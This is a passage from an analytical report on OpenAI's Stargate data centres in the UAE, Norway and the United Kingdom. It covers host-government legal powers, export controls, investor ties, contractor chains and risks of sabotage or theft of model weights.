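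Soliman's case is good for ordinary inference. If a missile hit the campus, OpenAI's partners could lose billions of dollars, but OpenAI would still have its models and could serve most users from elsewhere. The case is weaker for a long training run, because an attack would leave a large cluster idle or force OpenAI to find another one. It is weakest for an Emirati hospital or ministry that depends on a model inside the country. Until a second site opens, such a customer should keep a smaller model on its own computers or get permission in advance to send its data abroad in an emergency.

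## What power the host government gains over the compute

The Emirati government can influence the campus without stealing chips or copying models. It can give lawful orders to the people who run the site, and state-owned companies supply the site's electricity. The government is also unusually close to the landlord, G42, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser, controls the company.

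### Orders, electricity and visas

The mildest step is an order to disclose information, which could happen in an ordinary criminal case. Article 317 of the UAE's 2021 criminal code lets the courts punish anyone who withholds a document they are legally required to submit, according to the legal publisher Lexis Middle East. Prosecutors might use this to get Khazna's entry records or customer data OpenAI stores in the country. Two financial free zones, in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, have their own data-protection rules, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners. But federal criminal law still applies there, so OpenAI could not avoid such an order by registering a company in one of them.

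A court would have little reason to ask for model weights, since they are weak evidence of a crime. If OpenAI keeps the decryption keys in the United States, its local staff could not hand over readable weights, though officials could still pressure those staff.

American courts can also order a data centre in Texas to disclose information, but customers have more reason to worry about what the UAE government might do with it. CSIS cites a Wired article reporting that the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a company it controlled, carried out years of covert hacking and mass surveillance of journalists and activists. After a scandal in 2019, G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter.

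The host government could stop the machines within minutes by cutting their electricity. It could blame a shortage and restore the supply once it got what it wanted. It could also delay residence visas for foreign engineers, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate. These measures take little effort and are easy to reverse, which makes them more useful for bargaining than seizing the building would be.

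The government might also demand that its own work run first. In April 2026 it set a target of using AI agents in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. It is also planning its own computing capacity. In September, G42's cloud company Core42 agreed with the UAE Cyber Security Council to develop a cloud for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). If they build it, the government will have less reason to commandeer OpenAI's machines, at least in peacetime.

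### Seizure in wartime

The clearest power to seize the site is in the UAE government's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws*. The state can declare martial law when war or armed aggression endangers public security, and the Iranian attacks of 2026 would fit that description. It can also declare martial law to secure supplies for its armed forces, even if nobody has attacked the country.

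The UAE's president proposes martial law, and the Cabinet and the Supreme Council of the Federation (the rulers of the seven emirates) must approve it. It lasts up to six months, and the state can renew it. The decree declaring martial law names an authority that can temporarily seize "any facility, institution, company, store, building, or movable item", wording that covers a data centre and its servers. The owners are entitled to "appropriate compensation", but the law gives no formula for calculating it.

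The same authority can order people to do particular work and expel foreigners it considers a threat. Anyone who disobeys faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). The fine would be trivial for Oracle, but the risk of prison would give its engineers in Abu Dhabi a strong reason to comply.

A companion law on general mobilisation lets the state confiscate property and factories during an attack, again with compensation, according to The National's *If the UAE came under attack*. The law also requires exporters of materials useful to the military to get permission from the defence ministry and the armed forces. If officials counted AI chips among these materials, Oracle would need Emirati permission to take its servers out of the country, and perhaps an American licence.

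A government that seized the servers would gain computing power more easily than it would gain OpenAI's models. It could use the chips to run open-weight models, but it couldn't read OpenAI's weights without the keys unless its engineers managed to extract them from a machine that was still running.

Seizure would also be very expensive for the UAE. Amazon, Microsoft and other foreign companies have data centres there and would probably stop investing. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has presented AI services as a possible export for the country, and foreign customers would not rely on machines that the state had seized. Outright seizure therefore looks unlikely unless a war or a break with Washington had already driven those customers away.

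### Treaties and data embassies

Investment treaties can protect foreign companies from unlawful seizure and let them take the host state to international arbitration. The OECD's *Modernising the UAE's investment treaties* lists 96 of the UAE's bilateral investment treaties in force, including those with China, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States is not on that list, or on a second list of treaties signed but not yet in force.

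OpenAI and Oracle therefore appear to have no such treaty to rely on as American investors. Oracle might get some protection by owning its servers through a British or Singaporean subsidiary, if the relevant treaty covers companies with American parents. Even then, arbitration usually takes years and ends in a payment, so it would not promptly restore an interrupted service.

A data embassy offers a different kind of protection by letting a state store its records in another country under its own law. Estonia agreed the first with Luxembourg in 2017, after years of Russian cyberattacks, and Monaco later set up its own there. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, and India has explored an arrangement with the UAE, according to the Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*.

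G42 launched its own version, Digital Embassies, in January 2026. It proposed agreements between governments that would settle in advance whose law applied to the data. Core42 would control access and keep the records needed for audits. According to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), G42 was offering this as a hedge against disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries where land and energy are expensive.

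Neither G42 nor OpenAI has announced such an agreement for Stargate UAE. G42 wrote that the scheme complements the 5-gigawatt campus, so a foreign ministry might store protected data there. But any such agreement would be between the ministry's government and the UAE, and would not give OpenAI immunity from Emirati orders. The US and UAE could negotiate similar protection for American companies, and their unpublished framework of May 2025 may cover it.

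The Internet Policy Review calls data embassies a bet that "legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". This criticism is fair, though it applies to most legal protections. A treaty gives a country more to lose by breaking its promise, especially if it wants to sell hosting to other governments. But a treaty would not keep the power on during a serious dispute, and Bahrain's law gave no protection against Iranian missiles.

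### Landlord, investor and official

The UAE might never need to seize the campus formally, because Sheikh Tahnoun already controls G42, the company that leads it. If G42 restricted OpenAI's access to a building, OpenAI might not be able to tell whether the dispute was commercial or diplomatic. Its remedy would depend on the contract, which is not public and which OpenAI reportedly had not signed by mid-September.

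Sheikh Tahnoun also heads MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, G42 and the state's AI council founded it in March 2024 and expected it to eventually hold $100 billion in assets. CSIS notes that MGX became one of the four initial equity funders of Stargate in the United States in January 2025. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

These investments give Abu Dhabi another way to influence OpenAI, which needs enormous sums for new data centres and might hesitate to offend a backer. They also give Abu Dhabi a reason to treat the company well. If the Emirati government damaged OpenAI's business, MGX's shares in OpenAI would lose value, and its stake in the American sites might too.

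### The dispute over MGX and the Trump family

MGX also did business with World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. World Liberty issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. MGX used USD1 to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

A stablecoin issuer normally takes a dollar for each token, invests it in safe assets such as government bonds, and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, so its choice of USD1 was valuable to World Liberty.

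When BIS loosened export controls on the UAE in July 2026, it promised to review chip applications involving MGX favourably. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule "corrupt". She said that the royal behind G42 and MGX had "secretly bought a 49% stake" in World Liberty, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with that deal, a figure she attributed to his financial disclosure. She asked for Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to testify. Other Senate Democrats called for hearings on whether Emirati money had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

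The Commerce Department publicly attributed the rule to the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support in the war against Iran. CNBC's report, republished by ChinaTechNews, includes no response to Warren from the White House, MGX or World Liberty. CNBC also noted that nothing in the rule shows that the financial dealings influenced the department.

That is true, but a private motive would be unlikely to appear in a published regulation. The rule came four months after Iran began attacking the UAE, which fits the official explanation well. It also came after the business deals, which fits Warren's suspicion. MGX did not get a full exemption, which is slight evidence against a simple exchange of favours. Only internal records or testimony are likely to settle the matter.

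The financial ties could be a security problem even if they had no effect on the July rule, because American controls are useful only if officials are willing to enforce them. If BIS caught an Emirati company breaking the rules, the president would have to consider punishing a company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun, whom Warren describes as a co-owner of the Trump family's business. The sheikh might reasonably doubt that the president would do it.

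### What the American side could withhold

The American side can also put pressure on the UAE. Some measures would work within a day, and others would take years. The times in the table are estimates, and the spare-parts row assumes, as before, that 5 per cent of the chips fail each year.

| Measure | When the UAE would feel it | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its models and keys | Minutes to days | The chips, running other models |
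| OpenAI and Oracle recall their engineers | Days to weeks | The cluster, with more faults, until G42 found replacements |
| BIS stops deliveries of new chips | At once for new buildings, over several years for finished ones | All the installed chips |
| Nvidia stops software updates | Months to years | Existing software, with more and more unrepaired security flaws |
| Suppliers stop sending spare parts | Months to years | About 86 per cent of the chips after three years |

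OpenAI could act fastest, because it could withhold the keys to its models the next time a server restarted. This would hurt the Emirati government directly if its agencies had come to depend on those models. The government could prepare by keeping open-weight models ready, including Chinese ones, although they might be less capable.

BIS could quickly remove G42 or a government agency from the approved-entity list, and without new chips the finished data centres would gradually fall behind newer ones. If new chips did twice as much work for the same power every two years, a cluster that received none would, after four years, do a quarter of the work of a new one using the same power. The Middle East Institute argues that even delays in approving exports can significantly reduce the return on a data centre, because chips are at their best only briefly.

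In a week-long dispute, the UAE could cut the power and OpenAI could withdraw its models, but export controls would have little effect. Over several years, the American side would be much stronger, because the UAE could not easily find another supplier of comparable chips. The US government would also have to consider how the UAE might retaliate, since American troops use an Emirati air base and the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

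Foreign investors often lose bargaining power once they have built something they can't move, such as a mine or a refinery. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. At Stargate UAE most of the risk falls on the Emirati side, because G42 has paid for buildings that are of little use without American chips and customers. In late 2026 OpenAI could still leave at fairly low cost. Oracle would be in a weaker position if it owned billions of dollars' worth of servers there.

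OpenAI's position will weaken as it relies more on the site. If it had 10 gigawatts of capacity worldwide, losing the site's first 200 megawatts would remove 2 per cent of it, while losing the full gigawatt would remove 10 per cent. Emirati data rules add to this dependence. Federal law generally prohibits moving health data out of the country, with fines of up to 700,000 dirhams (about $190,000), according to the law firm Hadef & Partners. Serving an Emirati hospital therefore generally requires OpenAI to use a data centre in the UAE. The government could keep more customers at local sites by extending such rules to other kinds of data. It set up a federal AI and data authority in 2026, but had not yet issued the detailed regulations for its main data law when the law firm Al Tamimi & Company reviewed the change.

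### The strategic argument

Supporters of the Gulf deals think that the benefits to the United States outweigh these risks. Their case rests on four claims:

1. If the United States refused to sell, the UAE would turn to China.
2. American technology draws the UAE away from China.
3. The Gulf has electricity and money that American AI companies need.
4. The United States keeps enough control and gets enough in return.

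The Trump administration has argued that blanket restrictions could push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud already operate in the UAE. The Middle East Institute warns that if Washington turned the Gulf states away, China would quickly take its place.

Critics reply that China has too few good chips to replace the United States as a supplier. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, written after the May 2025 announcement, argues that only the United States can currently supply high-end chips at scale. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* adds that China cannot even meet its own demand. The critics are right that China could hardly have equipped a gigawatt campus in 2025. But Chinese companies can provide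 cloud services and open-weight models with far fewer chips. Chinese chip output may also grow, and a country that had spent years building on Huawei's software would be hard to win back.

G42's removal of its Chinese equipment is the best evidence that American technology changes Emirati behaviour. One Emirati strategist told the CSIS researchers that the country had "put all our eggs in one basket" by working with the United States. But the government still maintains ties with China. The public-services platform TAMM relied on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud in 2025, and a delegation of 140 senior Emirati officials visited China to discuss investment, Lawfare reported. An analyst told Middle East Eye that the UAE was the Gulf country "most serious about its strategic hedging", but that Washington did not seem to mind.

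G42 also made its largest concessions while it still needed American permission for every shipment. This supports selling chips with conditions, which CSIS describes as the Biden administration's approach, much more than it supports the July 2026 exemption. Supporters of the exemption could answer that the UAE would not have made those concessions without the prospect of better treatment, which Washington eventually had to deliver.

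The supporters have a good case on electricity. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of America's power in 2023, and CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* cites a projection that this share will triple by 2028. New sites in the United States often wait for permits and grid connections, while the Gulf states have plenty of cheap energy. The Gulf states also have capital, which the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, considers important because the world may spend $6.7 trillion on data centres by 2030.

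Senate Democrats objected that the deals would deprive American developers of chips and "slow the US AI buildout", according to the think tank CEPA. Their objection is strong if an American data centre has power and is waiting for chips, because it could have used the chips sent to Abu Dhabi. If the American site is waiting for power, it could not use those chips yet, so sending them abroad adds useful capacity. Both shortages exist, so the benefit of sending chips abroad is probably real but smaller than the campus's 5 gigawatts suggest. The benefit has also been slow to arrive, since the partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 but engineers were only starting to commission the first 200 megawatts in December 2026.

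LCRS Politica also warns of a race to the bottom. Once one American company uses cheap Gulf energy and money, its rivals may feel they have to follow, and an industry that the administration promised to build at home could gradually move abroad. The UAE has promised matching investments in American data centres to prevent this, and MGX's money for Stargate shows that some Emirati capital does reach them. But without a published formula, it is hard to tell whether those investments will keep pace with the campus's growth.

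The supporters' case is weakest on control of the compute and on what the United States gets in return. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) that it is unclear what the country got for relaxing its export controls. The proposed annual limit for the UAE had already risen from 100,000 chips to 500,000 without stricter security obligations, according to critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that the July rule then gave the UAE a status that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has.

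The administration can point to military help against Iran, trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment. These benefits are substantial, but the UAE had already provided much of this before July, so they don't show what the United States gained from the new rule. Washington may have received private commitments in return. If so, publishing them would answer much of the criticism.

Lawfare suggested that Washington could have asked for concessions such as limits on Emirati investment in Chinese AI companies and a switch from Chinese to American cloud services for government work. Washington could still ask for them when G42's approval expires in April 2027. The Emirati government's approval has no end date, so Washington would have to threaten to withdraw it, which is harder than attaching a condition to the next shipment.

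## The sites in Norway and the United Kingdom

OpenAI committed much less to its European projects than the announcements suggested. By December 2026 it had no direct lease at either site, and one of the two projects was on hold.

### Stargate Norway

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a 230-megawatt campus at Kvandal, near the Arctic port of Narvik. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale would design and build the campus and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company. The partners planned to have 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026 and hoped to add another 290 megawatts later.

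OpenAI wrote only that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning one of the first customers to rent capacity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to be an anchor customer. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI wanted about half of the campus but never settled terms with Nscale.

Microsoft took the capacity instead. On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that it would install more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik for Microsoft in 2027. Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it was going ahead in Norway and would get its computing power there through Microsoft. It had already promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the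 rent would come out of that sum.

Nscale announced in AAP's *Nscale Raises $2 Billion in Series C* that it would absorb its joint venture with Aker. Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

Norwegian reports from the autumn still use the old description. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, called OpenAI a customer at Kvandal on 2 September. Four weeks later, Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) described Nscale as building Stargate Norway with Aker and OpenAI. Neither article mentions the change in April, so they are weak evidence of a new contract. OpenAI could since have become a customer indirectly, through Microsoft. It said in April that it planned to do this, but a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that it was still examining an agreement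 on Norwegian capacity, according to heise's *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*.

*Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* ("Microsoft drops another Nscale contract"; Seglsten, 2026) reports that Microsoft declined an option to more than double its contract at Nscale's site in Texas. The November article does not report any cut at Narvik, but its headline is easy to misread because the article carries a photograph of Narvik.

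Much of the campus is still under construction. The contractor Hent has agreements for three buildings with a total capacity of 100 megawatts and expects to finish them in 2027. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have any model weights there yet.

### Stargate UK

The British plan was smaller. In September 2025 OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. Nscale would provide them at several sites, including Cobalt Park, a business park in north-east England. If they were GB300s, the first 8,000 would fill about 111 racks and draw 16 megawatts. All 31,000 would draw about 60 megawatts, less than a third of the power planned for the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

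The work planned for those chips was sensitive, though. OpenAI listed critical public services, finance, research and "national security partnerships" as uses, and said the project would let it run its models in cases where "jurisdiction matters". A British ministry might use a model hosted in Britain that it would not use if it were hosted in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI did not name a particular regulation in its statement. Bloomberg also linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to control spending before selling shares to the public.

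Two later deals probably do not concern Stargate UK, though they appear to. ITPro reported that Google would rent the capacity OpenAI had left behind, whereas heise described Google's site as a separate data centre in West London. Heise's account is more convincing because the only site OpenAI had named is some 400 kilometres from London.

In October, Microsoft pulled out of a deal to rent 23,040 chips at Loughton, north-east of London. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that grid officials had told Nscale they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also covers the withdrawal. OpenAI had not named Loughton as a Stargate site, but the withdrawal suggests that cheaper electricity alone might not be enough to restart Stargate UK, because a new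 site also needs a grid connection.

### OpenAI's other overseas sites

Elsewhere, OpenAI had mostly preliminary agreements as of early 2026, covering possible sites in Argentina with the energy company Sur Energy, in South Korea with Samsung and SK, and in Australia with the data-centre company NextDC. It had a firmer arrangement in India, where it was due to become the first customer of the Tata group's new data-centre business, starting at 100 megawatts. In the European Union, it had only expressed interest in joining groups bidding to build large AI data centres.

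### Renting from Microsoft, which rents from Nscale

If OpenAI runs a model at Narvik under the April plan, it will pay Microsoft, and Microsoft will pay Nscale. In July 2026 Nscale (2026) announced that a new company, Nordscale Operations, would manage the facilities. Nscale owns 51 per cent of it, and Nordkraft, a local energy company, owns 49 per cent. Nordscale plans to use outside firms for cleaning, logistics, maintenance, snow removal and "specialist technical services", so some people on site will work for none of these companies.

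The table compares this chain with the direct lease that OpenAI originally discussed. Nscale has announced who will manage the buildings. The other entries are inferences from how cloud companies usually divide the work.

| Task | Renting through Microsoft | Direct lease from Nscale |
|---|---|---|
| Running the building, power and cooling | Nordscale and its contractors | The same |
| Replacing broken parts | Technicians from Nscale, Nordscale or a supplier | The same |
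| Administering the servers | Microsoft, with Nscale probably keeping some access to the hardware | OpenAI, with Nscale probably keeping the same access |
| Choosing the model and holding its keys | OpenAI, perhaps using Microsoft's key system | OpenAI |
| Answering to OpenAI for a breach | Microsoft | Nscale |

The same people could touch the machines under either contract, so a technician bribed to plant a device would be just as dangerous. OpenAI would need the same defences, such as escorts and confidential computing.

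The chain adds a second group of administrators, but OpenAI would only be extending its trust in Microsoft to one more site. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and has administrators with access to those systems. Microsoft's size does not guarantee good security, however. In 2024 a US government review board concluded that the company could have prevented a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' emails.

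OpenAI would have less control over Nscale and its contractors if it rented through Microsoft than if it leased the site directly. In a direct lease, it could demand the right to inspect the building, approve contractors and read the entry logs. Through Microsoft, it can still ask for these things, but Nscale is contractually obliged to provide them only to Microsoft. If Microsoft's contract has weak security terms, OpenAI may not be able to fix them or even know about them.

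OpenAI would also learn of a breach later. If each contract allowed three days to report a suspected theft, a warning from Nordscale could take nine days to reach OpenAI through Nscale and Microsoft. It would take at most six if OpenAI leased directly from Nscale. If outbound traffic were limited to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need 9.3 days to send out a terabyte of weights, so the extra three days could be most of the time left to stop the copying. OpenAI could avoid the delay by monitoring its own servers and requiring immediate warnings from every company in the chain.

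Microsoft is much better able than Nscale to pay for a security mistake. Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). The company could not compensate OpenAI for a stolen model that had cost billions of dollars to train. Microsoft could, although cloud contracts usually cap damages and compensation would not recover the stolen weights.

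Another risk is that Nscale, which is losing money, might fail. Several Nordic banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export-finance agency, are among the lenders of a $790 million loan for Narvik (Nscale, 2026). If Nscale failed, the lenders would presumably want a say in who ran the site next. Microsoft has enough at stake there to protect its access, and might take over the operation itself. OpenAI would find that harder if it were the tenant.

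Renting through Microsoft looks at least as safe as a direct lease, provided that OpenAI keeps its own keys and gets breach reports directly. Without those terms, the longer chain of companies is a disadvantage.

### A Chinese tenant at another Nscale site

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was Nscale's largest customer in 2025. It provided nearly 75 per cent of Nscale's sales and rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dina (2026) in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. The chips are at Glomfjord, more than 200 kilometres south-west of Narvik, according to Seglsten (2026) in *Tiktok-eier utnytter smutthull ved Nscales datasenter i Norge*.

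Seglsten's headline calls this a loophole. It is the gap on renting that American rules left open until November 2026.

The new rule on remote access very likely covers this rental. A B200 scores about 36,000 on the American measure of chip performance, so 2,304 of them score about 83 million, roughly seven times the rule's threshold. Nscale would therefore need a licence by the February 2027 deadline, unless ByteDance uses the chips only for recommender systems, which are exempt. ByteDance may also use them for other purposes. A 2025 offering document described plans to rent chips to companies such as ByteDance to train and run AI models, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025).

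Nscale is also building a larger data centre at Glomfjord, which EconoTimes says is for ByteDance. It has had leaks, technical faults and a fire. *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026) reports that Nscale admits a delay of four months, while EconoTimes puts it at six. These problems happened at Glomfjord, not Narvik, although some reports do not name the site.

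Any risk to Microsoft's machines at Narvik from ByteDance's account at Glomfjord would come from what the two sites share, such as a network for managing servers or engineers with passwords for both. The account alone would not give ByteDance access to Microsoft's machines. Microsoft can ask Nscale to separate the two sites, and it has plenty of influence because it and Anthropic account for about 85 per cent of the value of Nscale's contracts.

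The case suggests that a European partner can need as much checking as an Emirati one. G42 had to give up its Chinese hardware and accept American conditions to get its chips. BIS imposed no such conditions on Nscale, because Norway is a close ally, and Nscale rented chips to a Chinese company.

### How the three host states compare

Norway and the United Kingdom look safer than the UAE in most respects, though American officials have less say over who buys chips there.

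| Question | UAE | Norway | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do chip buyers need a US licence? | Yes, unless they are on the approved list. G42's approval expires in April 2027 | Generally no, except Chinese-owned and some other restricted buyers | The same as Norway |
| Ties to the United States | Defence partner that hosts American troops, without a mutual-defence treaty | NATO member with close intelligence ties | NATO member, and part of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance |
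| Power to demand data or help | Criminal courts, and informal pressure through G42 | Police and court orders. Intelligence agencies can collect cross-border traffic | Notices and warrants, often secret, under the Investigatory Powers Act |
| Power to seize property in an emergency | Martial law for up to six months, renewable | Wartime requisition, with compensation | Emergency regulations, which Parliament must approve and which lapse after 30 days |
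| Government security standards | Unpublished American conditions, and G42's own system | Data centres must register and maintain adequate security | Critical national infrastructure since 2024. A 2025 bill proposed legal duties |
| Main physical threat | Iranian missiles and drones | Russian sabotage | Russian sabotage |

The standards in the bottom half of the table are general. Norwegian and British rules on data centres mainly aim to keep services running and protect customers' data. A site could meet them and still be far below the security level RAND recommends to stop a foreign state from stealing frontier model weights.

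### British and Norwegian legal powers

The British government has unusually strong powers to demand technical help from companies. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the means to carry out future warrants. These can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company normally may not reveal that the notice exists.

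In early 2025 the government reportedly used such a notice to demand access to encrypted backups held by Apple. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain. The Act covers foreign companies that provide communications services to people in the UK, and it defines those services broadly enough that ChatGPT may well qualify. If so, the Act still applies to OpenAI even though Stargate UK is paused.

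These notices concern users' communications, so they matter more to ChatGPT's customers than to anyone protecting weights. Equipment interference warrants are more relevant to weights, because they let British agencies hack a device to obtain communications or "any other information", which could in principle include a model. The agencies can also require communications companies to help. A minister and a judge would both have to find the intrusion necessary and proportionate, which would be hard to argue for copying a commercial product. Britain also has an easier way to study leading models, because developers voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test them before release.

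Norway's Security Act of 2018 mainly requires organisations to protect things that the country depends on. A ministry can bring a company under the Act if the company is important enough to essential national functions. The company must then assess its risks, secure its systems and report incidents, and some of its staff may need security clearance. A data centre that mostly serves foreign customers would not automatically qualify, but one that ran systems for the Norwegian armed forces might.

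The Act also lets the Norwegian government block activity that threatens national security. The government used this power in 2021 to stop a Russian-controlled company from buying Bergen Engines, which made engines for the Norwegian navy. It could probably also stop an unfriendly buyer from acquiring Nscale's Norwegian business.

During a search, Norwegian police can order anyone who deals with a computer system to provide the information needed to access it. A 2020 law also allows the foreign intelligence service, with a court's permission, to collect communications that cross Norway's border. Questions sent from Germany to a model in Narvik would cross that border, though encryption in transit would hide their contents.

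All three states could take over a data centre in a war, so they differ mainly in ordinary times. Norwegian and British courts can overrule ministers, and neither country's national security adviser controls the data centre's landlord. However, there is public ownership in Norway as well as in Abu Dhabi. Nordkraft, which owns the grid around Narvik and a share of Nordscale, is owned by local municipalities and a Swedish energy company, Jämtkraft.

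Norwegian officials have already shown some independence from the project. In September 2026 the energy regulator, NVE, accused Nscale of breaking the law by starting work at Narvik without a required study of how to use the waste heat. It threatened to fine Nscale if it did not submit the study by 15 November, even though a state agency was helping to finance the campus. A similar public dispute between an Emirati regulator and G42 seems very unlikely.

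### Sabotage and spying

Narvik is about 450 kilometres from Russia, well within range of its missiles. The town's port and railway to Sweden would carry NATO reinforcements in a war, and the nearby Evenes air station hosts fighters and submarine-hunting aircraft. The Abu Dhabi campus is also near a military base, one used by American troops.

A missile attack is much less likely at Narvik, because it would risk war with the whole of NATO. Russia has more reason to use methods it can deny. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in western Norway and released water for several hours. The head of Norway's Police Security Service (PST) later blamed pro-Russian hackers. PST also judged that Russia was likely to attempt sabotage in Norway that year.

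The same methods could disrupt a data centre that depends on remote hydropower and a few long power lines and cables. Cutting a line could stop the service for hours or days, but would not help an attacker obtain the weights. OpenAI could send most requests to another site in the meantime.

Spies on the staff are a greater threat to the model weights. In 2022 Norwegian police arrested a man who had posed as a Brazilian researcher at the university in Tromsø, about 150 kilometres north of Narvik, and accused him of spying for Russia. He returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange two years later. If an agent can get a university post under a false identity, another might get work with one of Nordscale's contractors. Norway's authorities would at least want to catch such a person as much as OpenAI would.

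Britain is farther from Russia but faces similar methods of attack. In 2024 men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, and a court later heard that they had acted for Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. Cobalt Park would be easier to approach than a fenced site in the desert because it is a business park with many other tenants. If OpenAI revives Stargate UK for national security work, it will probably need a separate, guarded building there or a different site.
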